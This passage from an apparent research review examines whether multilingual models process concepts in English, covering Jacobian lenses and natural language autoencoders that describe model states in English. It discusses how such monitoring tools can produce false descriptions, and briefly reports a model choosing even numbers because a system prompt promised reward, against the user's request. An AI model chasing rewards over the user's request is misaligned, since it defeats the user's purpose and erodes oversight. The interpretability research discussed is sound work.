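A Hindi rationale also passes through the middle layers. If those layers lean toward English, the model's Hindi and English sentences differ mainly in the last layers, where the model picks words in the target language. The argument therefore supports at most the claim that a model that is weak in Hindi may lose something at that final stage, and even this loss isn't inevitable. When Dumas and colleagues put their averaged states into a prompt that asks for a definition, Llama-2-7B wrote definitions in English, French and Chinese that were about as good as, or better than, those it wrote when given the word itself. The concepts were again simple nouns, so a complaint about a missing payment could be harder.

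English may also fit some parts of the computation worse than others. Harrasse and colleagues found that early and late layers remain largely specific to one language, as do circuits for articles and similar words. In Arabic, which their tokenizer often split into small fragments, the layers up to layer 3 were reassembling words. If a decision depends on a slang spelling, a polite verb form or a small word like the "each" in the pen-pal problem, some of the relevant processing may happen where the model isn't close to English. An English explanation can still mention such a cue, but the middle layers' closeness to English is no reason to expect that it will.

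The evidence-span experiment is a rough test of the argument. If asking for English brought an explanation closer to the model's computation, the words the model quotes when asked for English should matter at least as much to its answer as the words it quotes otherwise. Banerjee and colleagues found that they mattered less, as measured by comprehensiveness, in all 24 comparisons, although their test covers only the quoted words, not the English prose.

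The two models in that experiment differ in a way that fits the modest claim. Llama-3.1-8B leaned toward English in both Trinley and colleagues' and Qian and Scherrer's tests, while Lim and colleagues grouped Qwen2.5-7B with the models that move toward the language of the question. When the explanations had to be in English, comprehensiveness fell by an average of 0.08 in Llama and 0.21 in Qwen, so the drop was smaller in the model that leaned more toward English. This could easily be a coincidence, because there are only two models and they also differ in training data and vocabulary. Running the same deletion test on Gemma-2-27B and Aya-23-35B, which lie at opposite ends of Schut and colleagues' table, would test whether the pattern holds.

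## Describing internal states in English

When a separate tool describes a model's internal states in English, the use of English may reflect the tool rather than the model. Some of these tools list single words, and others write whole paragraphs.

### What a Jacobian lens does

The logit lens applies a model's output layer directly to a middle-layer state. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, add a correction for the way states change between layers. Their Jacobian lens measures how a tiny change to a middle-layer state would shift the model's final states, at the same token and at later ones. For a chosen layer, let h_t be the state at token t and f_t′ the final state at token t′. Then

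J = average of ∂f_t′ / ∂h_t over prompts and over all pairs with t′ ≥ t

lens(h) = softmax( U · norm(J h) )

Here U is the model's output matrix, norm is its usual rescaling, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. Leaving out J gives the logit lens. The team averaged over a thousand prompts resembling a model's training text, so the result lists words that the state tends to make the model say across many contexts.

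In one example, they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Chinese for the opposite of 小 (small). In the middle layers, the lens gave the English words "big" and "bigger" alongside the Chinese answer, 大. They then swapped the parts of the state that correspond to "big" and "bigger" for those for "long" and "longer", and the model answered 长 (long). They take this to suggest that the model "in some sense 'thinks in English'" in its middle layers.

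Another of their experiments shows that a word can appear in the lens without affecting the output. When Claude read a Spanish passage, the word "Spanish" appeared in the lens whether Claude was asked to name the language or just continue the text. After the team replaced "Spanish" with "French" inside the model, Claude said the language was French and gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The results were similar for eight passages.

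### London or 伦敦

J is an average over particular texts, so the choice of texts could affect which words the lens gives. In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) fitted one Jacobian lens on 100 English web texts and another on 100 Chinese ones, then applied both to the same states. One prompt was the Chinese for "The capital of China is Beijing. The capital of the UK is". At layer 26 of Qwen3.5-9B, the English-fitted lens gives "London" and the Chinese-fitted lens gives 伦敦, Chinese for London. Since the state is the same, the difference comes entirely from the lens.

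The team also checked whether the two words draw on the same information. Every word in the vocabulary has its own row in U, and they broke each row down into a small number of directions, or features, that many words share. If h̃ is the state after the lens has transformed it, the score of word v is

score(v) = Σ_i z_{v,i} · (d_i · h̃) + offset + remainder

where d_i is the direction of feature i and z_{v,i} is how much word v uses it. The same feature contributes most to the scores of "London" and 伦敦. These are the results for 80 prompts:

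| Layer of Qwen3.5-9B | The lenses give different top words | The same feature contributes most |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 80% | 26% |
| 24 | 66% | 70% |
| 26 | 51% | 75% |
| 29 | 62% | 70% |

The last column includes prompts where both lenses gave the same word, and in those cases the main feature nearly always matched. When the words differed, the main feature matched 44% of the time, as in the London example. The two lenses' full sets of feature contributions were still fairly similar, at about 0.70 on a scale where unrelated concepts score below 0.10.

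Two lenses might disagree a little simply because they were fitted on different texts. To measure this effect, He and colleagues fitted two lenses per language on separate sets of texts for another model, Ministral-3-8B. Lenses fitted in different languages gave different top words for 64 to 100% of prompts, depending on the layer, while lenses fitted in the same language did so for only 1 to 10%. The fitting language therefore accounts for most of the disagreement.

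For 39 of the 80 prompts on Qwen, the English-fitted lens produced words mostly in Latin script, while the other lens produced words mostly in Chinese script. A researcher with only one lens could have concluded that the model was working in English or in Chinese, depending on which lens they had. This split was less common when each lens was fitted on 300 texts.

The formula for J suggests that this happens because J is averaged over English texts. In those texts, the later layers usually turn concepts into English words, so the lens itself includes a step from concept to English word.

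This weakens the evidence that Claude thinks in English. Text resembling a model's training data is usually mostly English, so the English words may have come from the lens. Exchanging "big" for "long" provides stronger evidence because it changed the answer. It shows that a certain direction in the state matters, but the English name for that direction comes from the lens. A lens fitted on Chinese text might label almost the same direction 大. Repeating the exchange with such a lens would show whether the English words have any special role. The logit lens isn't fitted on any text, so this problem doesn't affect the earlier results from Wendler and colleagues or Schut and colleagues.

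The Jacobian lens doesn't always give English words. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* repeated the main experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B and found Chinese characters meaning "what does this mean", which seemed to affect how the model processed ambiguous input. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) uses the lens to compare a model's persona across languages. Fitting a second lens in another language would help studies like this tell which differences come from the model and which from the lens.

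A lens that gives one token at a time can also miss longer expressions. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a state that represents a black hole, for which the lens shows only "black". The Hindi phrase for "has not arrived" and its English translation would both have the same problem.

### From a state to a paragraph and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this limit with a tool that writes a short paragraph about each state. An autoencoder is a program that compresses something and then tries to rebuild it from the compressed version. Here, the compressed version is ordinary text:

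1. The model under study reads a text. The researchers take its state at one token, usually from a layer about two thirds of the way through.
2. A copy of the model, the verbaliser, receives the state in place of a word in a fixed prompt and writes four or five short passages about it.
3. Another copy, the reconstructor, reads only those passages and estimates the original state.
4. The verbaliser earns a higher reward the closer the estimate is to the original, and the reconstructor learns to make closer estimates.

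If h is the original state, ĥ the estimate and h̄ the average state, the share of variance recovered is

1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average state, and a score of 1 means it is perfect. The tools for three Claude models scored 0.6 to 0.8, so the text did not capture 20% to 40% of the variation.

This training signal doesn't require English, or even readable text. The English comes from an earlier stage, in which Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and described what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The researchers trained both copies on these summaries, which alone brought the score to 0.3 or 0.4. They then penalised the verbaliser for departing from the summaries' style. When they skipped the summary training in early experiments, some verbalisers began to produce garbled text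 even as reconstruction improved. So an English description isn't evidence that the state itself is close to English.

The descriptions can still be useful. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, and the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began. They suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. The team later found faulty training examples that paired prompts translated into English with answers left in the original language.

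But the descriptions contain many false claims. For a text about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a source that the text doesn't mention. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to look for recurring themes rather than rely on single claims.

### Why a good reconstruction can come from a false description

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a description can identify a state without being true. They imagine a description that lists apologetic words that trigger the state, such as "sorry", and then adds a claim that the model has chosen to break bad news gently. The listed words may be enough for the reconstructor. If so, replacing the added claim with one that the model is estimating the reader's social class might not make the reconstruction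 any worse.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues got some evidence on this by deleting individual claims from descriptions. Deleting a true claim harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one, although the results were noisy. Deleting a false claim related to the text also did more harm than deleting an unrelated one. Šekrst and Geld respond that one would expect this if the reconstructor rewards closeness to the right topic, since true claims are usually the closest. The deleted claims were also all about the text the model had read, not about what the model was doing with it.

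*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests the objection more directly, by using reconstruction to choose between rival descriptions of a state. Reconstruction favoured the true description in all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other states, but in only 56 to 64% of comparisons with fluent versions of the same description in which one, two or four claims had been made false. Guessing would give 50%. Reconstruction was therefore much better at identifying which state a description belonged to than at detecting false details, which it did poorly. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) also reports a case in which reconstruction depended on a description's wording even though the description was false.

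The best reply comes from experiments that edit a description and then check the model's behaviour. In one, the user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt said that even numbers would be rewarded. The model usually gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of a state, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's state. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did with no change or with a random one.

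Šekrst and Geld accept that this links the state to the choice. But they say the added difference may act like a new instruction, so the result doesn't show that the original state was a belief about rewards. That distinction matters less to an auditor who wants to know what affected an answer, and an edit that changes the answer as predicted is much better evidence than a good reconstruction. However, each claim needs its own experiment, and a similar edit to a planned rhyme, from "rabbit" to "mouse", worked only about half the time.

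The verbaliser does use the state, rather than merely guessing the nearby text and rewriting it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives evidence of this from models trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The descriptions named the word at 14 to 27% of the positions tested. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) combined states for three words in the pattern "king" minus "man" plus "woman". The descriptions named the expected fourth word, here "queen", in 80 to 87% of cases. However, naming the right concept does not explain what the model does with it.

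### Rewarding true claims

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tried to fix the training signal of a tool for Qwen3-8B by having another model reward claims that were true of the text and penalise false ones. The tool's descriptions became substantially more accurate when this reward was added near the end of training, but vague and full of hedging when it was applied throughout.

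They also found that better reconstruction doesn't always make the descriptions more useful. As training continued, the reconstruction reward kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at naming a plausible method for a maths problem and at revealing when a book was written.

One of Bazzani and Mossing's tests measures something close to faithfulness as this reference uses the word. They gave Qwen3-8B a multiple-choice question with a wrong option marked as correct, then removed the mark to see whether it had influenced the answer. A judge had to determine from the description alone whether it had. The judge's accuracy stopped improving after the first fifth of training. They also cite work by Karvonen and colleagues in which such descriptions were no more useful than the transcript for predicting whether changing the prompt would change a model's behaviour.

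The judge in the factuality training could compare claims only with the text. Claims about the model's reasoning are harder to check. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* gives the example of a description that mentions dogs when the model is reading a baking recipe. The description is probably wrong, but nobody can rule it out without knowing what the model computed.

### Hindi states and English descriptions

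No published test found so far compares natural language autoencoders on inputs in different languages, or compares their English descriptions with descriptions in the input language, so the effect of forcing the descriptions into English is unmeasured.

Some experiments come close to testing whether English descriptions remain accurate when the input is in another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues translated finished descriptions into French, and reconstruction became only slightly worse. The reconstructor can evidently use French, but the verbaliser had already chosen what to include while writing in English. The same researchers also ran the tool on MMMLU, a set of exam questions translated into many languages, to look for signs that the model suspected a test. They didn't report whether the descriptions were less accurate for questions in some languages. Bazzani and Mossing's "native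 language" test uses essays written in English by people with nine different first languages, so the input is always English.

The obvious experiment would train two tools on the same states from Hindi messages, one starting from English summaries and the other from Hindi ones. Hindi often takes more tokens than English for the same content, so a shared token limit would put the Hindi tool at a disadvantage. People who read Hindi would count the false claims each tool makes about each message. Reconstruction scores alone would show only which language identifies the states better, and Šekrst and Geld's objection would apply to both tools.

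Researchers would also need to edit the descriptions. In the bank example, they could change "the money has not arrived" to "the money has arrived" in each language, convert each edit into a change in the model's internal state, and measure how often the model then sends the message to a different queue. If the Hindi edits worked more often, the English descriptions would probably be missing something that the model uses. This would take substantial computing power, but a well-equipped laboratory could manage it. For Gemma-3-27B, the main stage of training took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips.
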